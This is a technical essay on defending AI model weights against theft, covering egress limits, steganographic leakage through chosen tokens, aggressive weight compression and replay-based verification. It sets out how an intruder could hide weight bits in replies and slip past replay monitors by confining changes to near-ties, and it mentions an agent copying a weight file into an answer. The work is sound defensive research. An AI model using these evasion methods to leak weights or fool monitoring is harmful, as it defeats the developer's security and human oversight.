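The supervisor needs no access to the inference software's memory. An intruder in that software could still crash it deliberately to send data, choosing the minute, code and component of each crash. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, and the three choices together carry at most about 20 bits per crash. A thousand crashes a day would leak about 2.5 kilobytes, and leaking a terabyte at that rate would take over a million years. By contrast, one GPU memory dump sent to the same log store would contain an eighth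 of the model.

After a restart, the server can rerun the interrupted request with the same seed and send the reply it would have sent before. If the model caused the failure, the second attempt will probably fail too, so the policy also needs an error code for requests that the server accepted but couldn't finish.

A reviewer can test the finished system with the set-up from the timing test, in which two models of the same shape have to produce the same tokens. The reviewer stops processes, fills disks, sends broken images and disconnects accelerators at the same points in both runs, and compares what reaches each sink. The comparison can detect weights that a program has compressed or printed as text, which a search for known values might miss. Clocks and random identifiers have to match in both runs, or the reviewer will find thousands of harmless differences.

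## Limiting how much a compromised server can send out

Clean logs and fixed error codes don't help much against an intruder who controls the inference software, because that software also produces the replies. Where "large" and "big" would both fit in a sentence, the intruder can send "large" if the next bit of the weights is 0 and "big" if it is 1, and an accomplice with a customer account can read off the bit. Nobody can prove that hostile software won't do this, but a company can limit how many bits leave the server each day. Weights are so large that a daily limit may protect them even after an intruder has taken over the server.

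### Counting the possible messages

Quantitative information flow is the study of leaks measured in bits. Its most useful result for an egress limit is that a channel with N possible outputs releases at most log₂ N bits, whoever chooses the outputs. In terms of entropy,

H(w) − H(w | view) = H(view) − H(view | w) ≤ H(view) ≤ log₂ N

The first step holds because the view contains exactly as much information about the weights as the weights contain about the view. The last step holds because the entropy of N possible outcomes is at most log₂ N, which it reaches when all are equally likely.

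A similar bound applies to guessing. If an attacker can guess the whole secret with probability p before seeing any output, the probability afterwards is at most Np. Each answer from the threshold server has two possible values, so N = 2, and the best attacker's chance doubled with each query, from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens carries at most 17 bits, so a 500-token reply carries at most 8,500 bits. Encryption, clever prompts and hidden codes can't raise these limits.

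The count has to include everything the intruder can vary. If 1,000 replies are ready and the intruder chooses the order they are sent in, that order can carry log₂(1000!), or about 8,500 bits, as much as one more reply. Sending replies in the order the requests arrived removes this choice, just as the schedule in the previous sections removes the choice of timing.

### A trillion tokens a day

The trillion-parameter model from earlier has 8 × 10¹² bits of weights, at 8 bits per parameter. Assume it runs on a very busy service that sends 10¹² tokens a day. For comparison, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early detailed proposal for this defence, cites a statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens.

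An intruder who uses all 17 bits of every token can steal the weights in about 11 hours, but every customer would receive gibberish, so somebody would notice. At 1 bit per token, which an intruder could hide in normal-looking text, the theft takes 8 days. At 0.03 bits per token, it takes about 267 days.

These figures assume the thief collects every reply. An accomplice with ordinary accounts gets far fewer. In the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported, Alibaba's accounts reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At 2,000 tokens each, that would be 0.6% of the example service's traffic, and the theft would take 78 days at 17 bits per token or 3.7 years at 1 bit. But a company shouldn't count on the thief getting so few replies. An intruder who has also taken over the machines that deliver the replies sees all of them, and customers post many replies on the web, where anyone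 can collect them.

The time needed also depends on how many servers are compromised. If 2,000 servers share the traffic equally, one of them would need 941 days to send out the weights at 17 bits per token, and ten would need 94. But the servers probably all run the same software, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one is likely to work on the rest.

### Images, audio and video

Text is the easy case. A compressed image of 1.5 megabytes has room for as many bits as 700,000 tokens, so 670,000 images could hold the whole model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* estimates how much difference this makes with a simple model of an attack through fake customer accounts:

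T = M / (k × E × N × s)

T is the number of days, M the size of the weights in bits and k how many times smaller the attacker makes them by compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. (The paper defines its compression ratio as the fraction left, 1/32, and multiplies by it, which comes to the same thing as dividing by 32.)

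The paper assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. That share comes from research on text, in which each word of about 40 bits can hide up to 5. The formula then gives these times:

| What each account receives per day | Bits | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
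| The same plus one image | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of audio | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Any one cell may be inaccurate, since the researchers assumed the same hidden share for every medium. But adding video makes the theft nearly 40,000 times faster, and no plausible error in the assumptions would offset that.

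A company can avoid most of the problem by sending only the language model's text through the gate and using a separate machine, with less valuable weights, to turn it into speech. Half an hour of speech at 150 words a minute is about 6,000 tokens, or 102,000 bits at most, compared with 230 million bits for the audio file. This doesn't work for a model that produces sound or pictures directly, and the company may need to choose between the two designs before training.

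### How small a stolen model can get

An attacker will compress the weights before sending them. Companies compress models too, but theirs must run efficiently, whereas an attacker can accept a file that takes weeks of computing to restore. The method in *Aggressive Compression* splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces every group with the nearest entry in a shared list. With groups of eight weights and a list of 256 entries, each group becomes an 8-bit index, or 1 bit per weight. The attacker then encodes the remaining errors in the same way, one to four more times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the list and trains the model further to repair the damage from compression.

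The researchers tested this on two small open models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The paper describes the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier version of the work by Brown and Mazeika, also gave 16-fold as the upper figure. The exam score fell by only 1.6 points. Prediction of ordinary web text suffered more. The loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means the model was about 1.5 times as uncertain about each token. The repair training can't have supplied the knowledge, because random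 weights given the same training scored 25.6%.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight. Its repair training used 50 million tokens instead of a billion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's size or the shorter training caused the loss. Someone who had stolen a frontier model would presumably pay for the longer training.

The paper's figure of up to 100-fold compression is extrapolated from Llama 3 70B, whose compressed weights stayed very close to the originals, by average squared error, down to 0.1 bits per weight. The researchers did not rebuild the model from the compressed weights and test it. It is also risky to compare models by squared error, because small weights alone can make it low. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve, compressing them to 0.1 bits each could remove at most about 13% of the squared error that comes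 from replacing them all with zero. Real weights have more structure than that, but a test would have to establish how much more.

Sixteen-fold compression reduces each weight from 16 bits to 1. The example model already uses 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1 bit per weight makes it only eight times smaller.

| Bits leaked per token | 8 bits per weight | 1 bit per weight | 0.1 bits per weight (extrapolated) |
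|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 11 hours | 1.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 | 8 days | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 0.03 | 267 days | 33 days | 3.3 days |

A specification should therefore state the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, not the size of the file on disk. One bit per weight seems a reasonable planning figure, and the company should revise it as compression improves.

Making weights harder to compress has not achieved much. Training a model to have less correlated rows in its matrices made the compressed file 3% to 10% larger. The researchers also tried regularly rotating the matrices in ways that leave the model's replies unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker can undo much of this with standard linear algebra, although relearning a complete model from the pieces looked considerably harder than fixing one layer. The researchers had more success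 with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it, and it only helps after the theft.

### Compressing the replies

The defender can use compression as well. Ordinary text is much more predictable than weights, so it compresses better, and a limit on the compressed size of replies leaves less room for stolen data than a limit on their raw size.

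In Redwood Research's design, the valuable model runs in an inner data centre and customers connect to an outer one. Both centres hold a copy of a weaker model that the company could tolerate losing. The inner centre encodes each reply with arithmetic coding, which uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the weaker model gives probability p. A token with a probability of 0.99 takes 0.014 bits, one with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 131,072 takes the full 17. The gate between the centres counts the bits, and the outer centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to recover the text. If an intruder fills the encoded reply with weights, the gate still counts every bit, and the outer centre decodes the reply into strange text.

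In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their uncompressed size. Adding small adapters for different topics, chosen based on the prompt, reduced this to 10%. If the same ratio held for 17-bit tokens, each would take about 1.7 bits. Redwood Research got below 1 bit per token with small models and no random sampling, but thought reaching 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures.

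Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible saved more space, shrinking solutions to competition mathematics problems to about 3.5% of their original size. Customers then receive the rewrite instead of the original answer, which matters if they wanted the explanation.

Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method sends no text. A small model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, the large model answers them, and the small model revises its draft. Only ten bits cross the boundary, which for a 333-token reply is the 0.03 bits per token in the table above. The large model's answers contributed little, even though it was given the correct solution. A customer paying for the large model would therefore mostly be getting the small one. On grade-school mathematics problems that the small model had failed and the large one could solve, the method fixed 23% of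 the failures, and the small model fixed 19% when it answered its own questions. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 7.9% and 6.5%.

Lossless compression is the more practical option, but both copies of the weaker model must compute exactly the same probabilities, because a rounding difference at one token can garble everything after it. Running the weaker model twice for every reply also costs money and adds delay.

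### Choosing the limit

If the smallest copy worth stealing is S bits and the company needs D days to find an intruder, the limit can be at most S / D bits per day. For the example model at 1 bit per weight, with 30 days for detection, that is about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ bits per day. Honest replies at 1.7 bits per token need 1.7 × 10¹² bits per day, about 50 times as much, so this service can't carry its traffic under a limit that allows 30 days for detection.

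Limiting outgoing data can greatly slow the theft of a large model with relatively few users. Suppose a company's strongest model has 10 trillion parameters and sends 10 billion tokens a day. Its replies need 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits a day, and at that rate even a copy compressed to 1 bit per weight would take 588 days to send.

Whether egress limits work therefore depends mostly on the ratio of tokens sent to parameters. Redwood Research argued that this ratio should be low for a developer's best model. A common rule at the time was to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and a developer expecting to generate far more than that would do better to spend more on training. Redwood Research acknowledged that the argument is weaker for cheap, popular models. The example service sends as many tokens in one day as its model has parameters. Redwood Research gave about a 25% chance that upload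 limits could cheaply stop all theft except physical theft, and a 60% chance that a serious effort would at least be a useful line of defence.

The extra days help little unless someone is looking for the intruder. At the 0.1% daily chance of detection used in *Aggressive Compression*, a 588-day theft still succeeds 56% of the time. At 1%, it succeeds 0.3% of the time. Defenders could detect the intruder through intrusion alarms, through customers who notice odd replies, or by recomputing a sample of replies on a trusted machine.

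### Enforcing it

The output gate at the edge of the cluster has to measure outgoing data independently, since an intruder would falsify any count from the inference software. It should also build every outgoing packet itself, so that an intruder can't hide data in headers or padding. Redwood Research suggests bringing all cables through a single opening and splitting the light in the optical fibre, so that several independently built counters can measure the same traffic. The outgoing cable can also be physically slow, since all the example service's compressed replies would average only 20 megabits per second, about as much as four video streams.

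Demand isn't steady, which makes a single number awkward. If traffic at the busiest time is three times the average, a limit on speed alone has to allow 60 megabits per second, and an intruder who used that speed all day could send 5.2 × 10¹² bits. A better rule combines a daily rate r with a reserve b that builds up in quiet hours:

bits sent in any t days ≤ b + r × t

With r = 2 × 10¹² and b = 5 × 10¹¹, the service can run at triple its average demand for nearly four hours. Sending the full 8-bit weights would take at least 3.75 days, compared with about a day and a half under the speed limit alone. A copy at 1 bit per weight would still take only six hours.

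Each server also needs its own quota, or one compromised machine could use the whole fleet's allowance. If each of the 2,000 servers may send up to three times its average share, one server would take over seven years to send the 8-bit weights. But these quotas add up to three times the fleet's allowance, so the company still needs the fleet-wide count. A company with several sites has to divide the allowance among them or connect their counters.

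When the allowance runs out, the gate must delay or refuse replies. An intruder can therefore cause an outage by using up the allowance, though that would at least attract attention. Raising the limit automatically whenever demand rises is dangerous, because an accomplice can create demand by opening accounts.

For the sample policy, this suggests an eighth rule:

8. All data leaving the weight servers counts towards the limit b + r × t, including logs and administrators' traffic. Two named managers must approve any increase, which states the number of extra bits and expires within a day.

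Some legitimate transfers won't fit within the limit. One of the 192-gigabyte memory dumps from the previous section would use three-quarters of a day's allowance. A site can still receive new weights quickly, since the limit applies only to outgoing data and incoming cables can be fast and one-way. Sending weights to another site is harder, because the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. The standard acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange very large updates constantly.

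A company's own staff may use more tokens than its customers, particularly if AI agents do much of its research. Redwood Research proposes putting researchers' machines in an intermediate zone next to the inner data centre, with one limit between the two and a stricter one between the intermediate zone and the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest removing the model's reasoning and aggregating results before anything leaves the protected zone. Limits between machines inside the company also slow an intruder trying to gather the pieces of a model at one exit. These limits can't be strict between accelerators running the same model, because those accelerators must constantly exchange data.

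A limit of this kind does not protect small secrets. At 2 × 10¹² bits a day, a server could send an adapter with 100 million 8-bit parameters in 35 seconds and a ten-page description of a training method in about a hundredth of a second. Insights about training methods can also leak through conversations and visible screens, according to another RAND report. The limit also does not stop an intruder from running the model on the company's own machines, which Redwood Research considers less bad than theft but still potentially very harmful.

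### Who uses egress limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced egress limits around the systems that hold its weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and, unlike most of the company's other new controls, experimental. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough. It also reported that setting limits had an immediate benefit because it forced staff to find out what data was leaving and why. The security standard that these controls served did not aim to stop states that specifically target the company.

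Thiergart and colleagues' March 2026 draft goes further by requiring hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data. It doesn't set the thresholds, and it says a company needs other controls if its model isn't much larger than the outputs it has to send. The example service would need those other controls.

In 2025, Anthropic described egress limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

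## Checking replies for hidden data by replaying them

In a replay check, a company runs queries again on a second machine that it trusts. The aim is to tell honest replies from ones that carry stolen weights, which an egress limit can't do. The weights, prompt, settings and seed are fixed, and together they almost completely determine which token an honest server sends. If the replay produces "large" but the server sent "big", the cause is either rounding or tampering.

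Replaying a reply is a much stricter test than checking whether it looks normal. One simple filter of the latter kind measures how predictable a reply is to another language model and flags surprising text. It catches gibberish, but it may pass both "large" and "big", so the choice between them could still carry hidden data.

### How the seed picks a token

The serving program vLLM uses Gumbel-max sampling, which gives every token the same probability as the sampling method described earlier but runs faster on GPUs. The software draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token, converts it to gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and picks the token with the highest total

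sᵢ = zᵢ + T gᵢ

For example, three tokens might have logits of 2, 1 and 0, with a temperature of 1 and draws of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. The converted draws are −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and adding them to the logits gives totals of 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. The second token has the highest total, by 0.69, so the sampler picks it. Anyone who has the logits and the seed can repeat this calculation.

The verifier runs the server's reply through the model in one forward pass and works out, at each position, which token the seed would produce given the tokens before it. If the verifier generated the reply again instead, a single mismatch would change everything after it. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a machine typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second when checking a reply this way as when generating one.

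### Honest mismatches

Two uncompromised machines compute slightly different logits, because the order in which they add numbers varies with the batch size, the type of GPU and the way the company splits the model across GPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert. These differences usually don't matter when the winning token leads by 0.69, but they could reverse the ranking of two tokens with totals of 2.5000 and 2.5001.

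In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured this noise on three open models. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly under a shared seed, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. They score a mismatch by subtracting the served token's total from the winning token's. If the server in the example had sent the first token, the gap would be 2.50 − 1.81 = 0.69.

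For Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, the gap was at most 0.12 for 99.9% of tokens, not counting a few in 10,000 that the verifier's sampling filters had excluded. When the server used the wrong seed, one token in ten had a gap of 2.16 or more. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, 99.9% of tokens had a gap of at most 0.01 when both machines used H200 GPUs, but that limit rose to 4.02 in one test with the server on an A100. A verifier should therefore use the same GPUs and software settings as the server where possible.

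Comparing internal activations cannot replace comparing tokens, because an intruder can write any text, run the correct model over it and report activations that match. Karvonen and colleagues did find that activations could reveal, within about two tokens, that a model had been compressed to 4 bits.

### From scores to a limit in bits

The next step is to estimate how likely it is that noise alone produced a given gap. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, write a simple version of this score as

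score = log Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Δ is the gap, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. With σ = 1, the right token scores −0.69, a token with a gap of 0.69 scores −1.16, and one with a gap of 5 scores −8.5.

The 2025 paper sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if its score is above a threshold. Below it, a token is suspicious if it is among the model's likeliest tokens and dangerous otherwise. A safe token can carry at most log₂ k bits, where k is the number of tokens that would have passed at that position. A suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits if, for example, the class is limited to the eight likeliest tokens, and a dangerous token can carry up to the full 17 bits.

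The paper defines security through a game. The corrupted server receives a random string of n bits, which stands in for the weights, and writes a reply. The verifier checks the reply, and an accomplice who has seen the reply guesses the string. The attacker wins if the verifier does not flag the reply and the guess is right. A checking policy is secure with parameters α and ε if it flags honest replies with probability at most α and no attacker wins with probability more than 2⁻ⁿ + ε.

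If M different replies would pass the check, the attacker wins with probability at most M/2ⁿ, by the counting argument behind egress limits. Suppose a 500-token reply has one acceptable token at 490 positions and two at the other ten. Then M = 2¹⁰, and the reply can hide at most 10 bits, compared with 8,500 without the check. The bound holds even if the accomplice knows the seed and has an exact copy of the model's probabilities.

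The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the usable capacity to under 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. The false-positive rate is 0.01% in the main text but 1% in the abstract.

The factor of 200 overstates the practical improvement because it assumes that, without the check, an intruder would send gibberish at 17 bits per token. The check reduces that to half a percent, or 0.085 bits per token. Compared with an intruder who hides 1 bit per token in normal-looking text, the check slows the theft by a factor of about 12. On the example service with a trillion tokens a day, stealing a copy compressed to 1 bit per weight would take 12 days instead of one.

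Ordinary prompts are also a favourable case for the defender. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that hostile prompts reduced the slowdown to between 60 and 118 times on six models. An accomplice writes only a small part of a service's prompts, though, so the slowdown for most traffic would stay close to the figure for ordinary prompts.

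*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agreements about what AI hardware may compute. The better a permitted computation predicts each output token, the less information the tokens can carry about the results of an undeclared computation.

### What the check has to trust

These limits assume that the intruder has no side channels and can't tamper with the log, the seed, the verifier or the choice of replies to check. An output gate can provide much of this protection because it handles every request and reply. It can write the log itself and block any reply that doesn't belong to a logged request. The log must contain the prompt as the gate received it, because a prompt reported by the inference software might already contain weights.

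The gate should also draw the seed. An intruder who chose the seed could keep rerunning the honest model until a reply happened to carry the bits they wanted to send, and that reply would match exactly on replay. The gate has to limit retries for the same reason.

The verifier needs its own copy of the model from separate storage, since two machines that loaded the same altered file would produce matching replies. Someone could steal the weights from this second copy too. But the verifier can be slow and nearly isolated, because it only has to send out a verdict on each reply.

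A cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly would remove the need to trust a second machine, but producing one is far too slow for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Adding up evidence over many replies

The 2025 paper leaves the company to decide when scores justify an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an obvious rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, on four models. It raised a false alarm on 98% to 100% of honest streams of 250 replies. A result like this is expected, because at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 250 honest replies containing 70,000 tokens will include about seven wrongly classed as dangerous. The rule also missed every attack by an intruder who lacked the seed, because that intruder picked from the model's most likely tokens, which are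 classed as suspicious at worst.

Between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, so simply looking for mismatches doesn't work either. The researchers' own method therefore considers how far the right token led the runner-up, because noise easily reverses a narrow lead but rarely a wide one. The method sets seven thresholds for the lead and records, for each threshold, whether a reply contains a wrong token where the lead was at least that wide.

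Call such an error an event, and let q be an upper limit on the share of honest replies that contain one. The evidence for tampering starts at 1, and each reply multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply contains an event and 0 if not. The method chooses λ from earlier replies only. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A reply with an event multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and one without halves it. If 10% of honest replies contain an event, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow on average. If tampering raises the share to half, each pair of replies multiplies the evidence by about 2.75, and it passes 200 after about ten replies.

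The full method averages the evidence across the seven thresholds and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance of this happening on honest traffic is at most 1 in 200 (0.5%), however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the risk that their estimates of q are too low, so the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

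They tested two kinds of intruder, one without the seed and one who uses it to confine changes to near-ties.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Median replies to detection, intruder without seed | Highest rate tested, intruder with seed | Streams detected within 250 replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 bits per token | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 bits per token | 1.7% |
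| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 bits per token | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 bits per token | 0% |

The method detected every attack by an intruder who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms on honest streams. An intruder who had the seed went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.03 bits per token, enough to steal a 1-bit copy of the example model in 33 days. Honest streams from the two mixture-of-experts models contain more mismatches, which makes hidden data harder to detect, but four models are too few to show that the architecture is the reason.

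The tests were fairly small. Each model's 1,000 streams came from resampling the same 250 replies. The server also handled one request at a time, so there was no noise from changing batches. The calibration set was small too, and after 125 honest replies with no events, the method still has to allow for events in up to 5.6% of honest replies. With 12,500 such replies, that limit would fall to 0.06%. A large company could easily collect that many, which might expose some of the attacks that went undetected in these tests.

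### Who holds the seed

Inference software normally does the sampling, so an intruder who controls it has the seed. To keep the seed secret, a company could move sampling into a separate trusted component. The inference software would send it the logits, and the component would add the random numbers and pick the token. If the service samples only from the 50 most likely tokens, the component needs only 50 logits per generated token instead of 100,000. The intruder could still falsify the logits, but wouldn't know which changes would pass as rounding errors.

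A weaker measure is to give the server the random numbers for each token only after it has committed to the previous token. This stops the intruder from searching ahead for replies with many near-ties.

The accomplice shouldn't get the seed either, which is a good reason not to let customers set it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assumed decoders that also need logprobs. Withholding logprobs blocks those decoders, though a slower code could work from the tokens alone.

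### Removing the noise

If honest machines agreed on every bit, the verifier could require an exact match, and the choice of tokens would carry no hidden data. Until recently, getting this agreement slowed inference substantially. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed repeatable results cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

The slowdown from making replies repeatable has since fallen a lot. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the developer's own repeatable kernels as having minimal overhead. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made two popular serving programs repeatable while adding only 4% to 17% to the time per output token. The programs' existing repeatable modes added 67% to 930%. Replies from a 70-billion-parameter model also matched bit for bit when the researchers rescored them, as a replay check requires.

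For a company with one type of GPU, exact matching now looks like the better choice. Its main disadvantage is that the verifier has to run the same kernels as the server, so one flaw in that code could compromise both, whereas a statistical check can tolerate independently written software. Exact matching still depends on a trusted log and seed.

### Checking everything or a sample

If the verifier replays every reply, the gate can hold each one until it passes. If replaying a reply costs a fifth as much as writing it, this would add about 20% to the computing bill, plus some delay. When a reply fails, a trusted machine can write a new one, so a false alarm wastes a little time but doesn't start an investigation.

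Checking a random sample takes much less computation than checking every reply, but it finds tampering only after some data has left. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, however large the service is. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The example service would send about two billion 500-token replies a day, so checking one in 10,000 would mean 200,000 replays a day. At that rate, if an intruder without the seed altered every reply, the verifier would have the 14 replies it needed in about six seconds.

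The figure of 460 is useful only if the verifier can recognise an altered reply. An intruder who changes one reply in a hundred may raise the overall error rate too little for the evidence to add up, though the theft then takes a hundred times as long. The company should also add up evidence separately for each machine, because results from thousands of uncompromised servers could otherwise hide one that an intruder controls.

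The sample policy can include the check as a ninth rule:

9. The gate draws every seed and logs the request, seed and reply before it sends the reply. A separate verifier replays a secret random sample of at least one reply in 10,000, using its own copy of the model, and reports only whether each reply passed.

Replay checks are useful even if nobody tries to steal anything. Karvonen and colleagues detected that a model had been compressed to 4 bits within 300 output tokens. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

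### When prompts or software change

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, model and serving software stay like those used for calibration. New customers may send prompts that lead to more near-ties, and a faster kernel may round differently. The company then has to recalibrate on machines it knows to be clean, because an intruder's tampering during calibration would become part of the baseline.

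Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, needs a different check. The server has to record how it chose each token, and the verifier has to run both models. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which may let replies carry more hidden data. Neither of the 2025 papers tested speculative decoding, although many services use it.

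### Small secrets and correct replies

Like egress limits, replay checks don't protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens. The example service could leak an adapter with 100 million 8-bit parameters in 38 minutes. Keys should therefore stay in separate hardware that the inference software can't read.

A successful replay shows only that the server sent what the model should have produced. It can't detect distillation, because a distiller trains on correct replies. It also can't detect a leak that the model produces when it runs correctly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly excludes such leaks from its protection. Suppose an agent reads part of a weight file and copies it into an answer. The verifier runs its own copy of the model with the same seed and the same logged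 text, including what the agent read from the file. Every token matches, so the replay succeeds even though the answer contains part of the weights.
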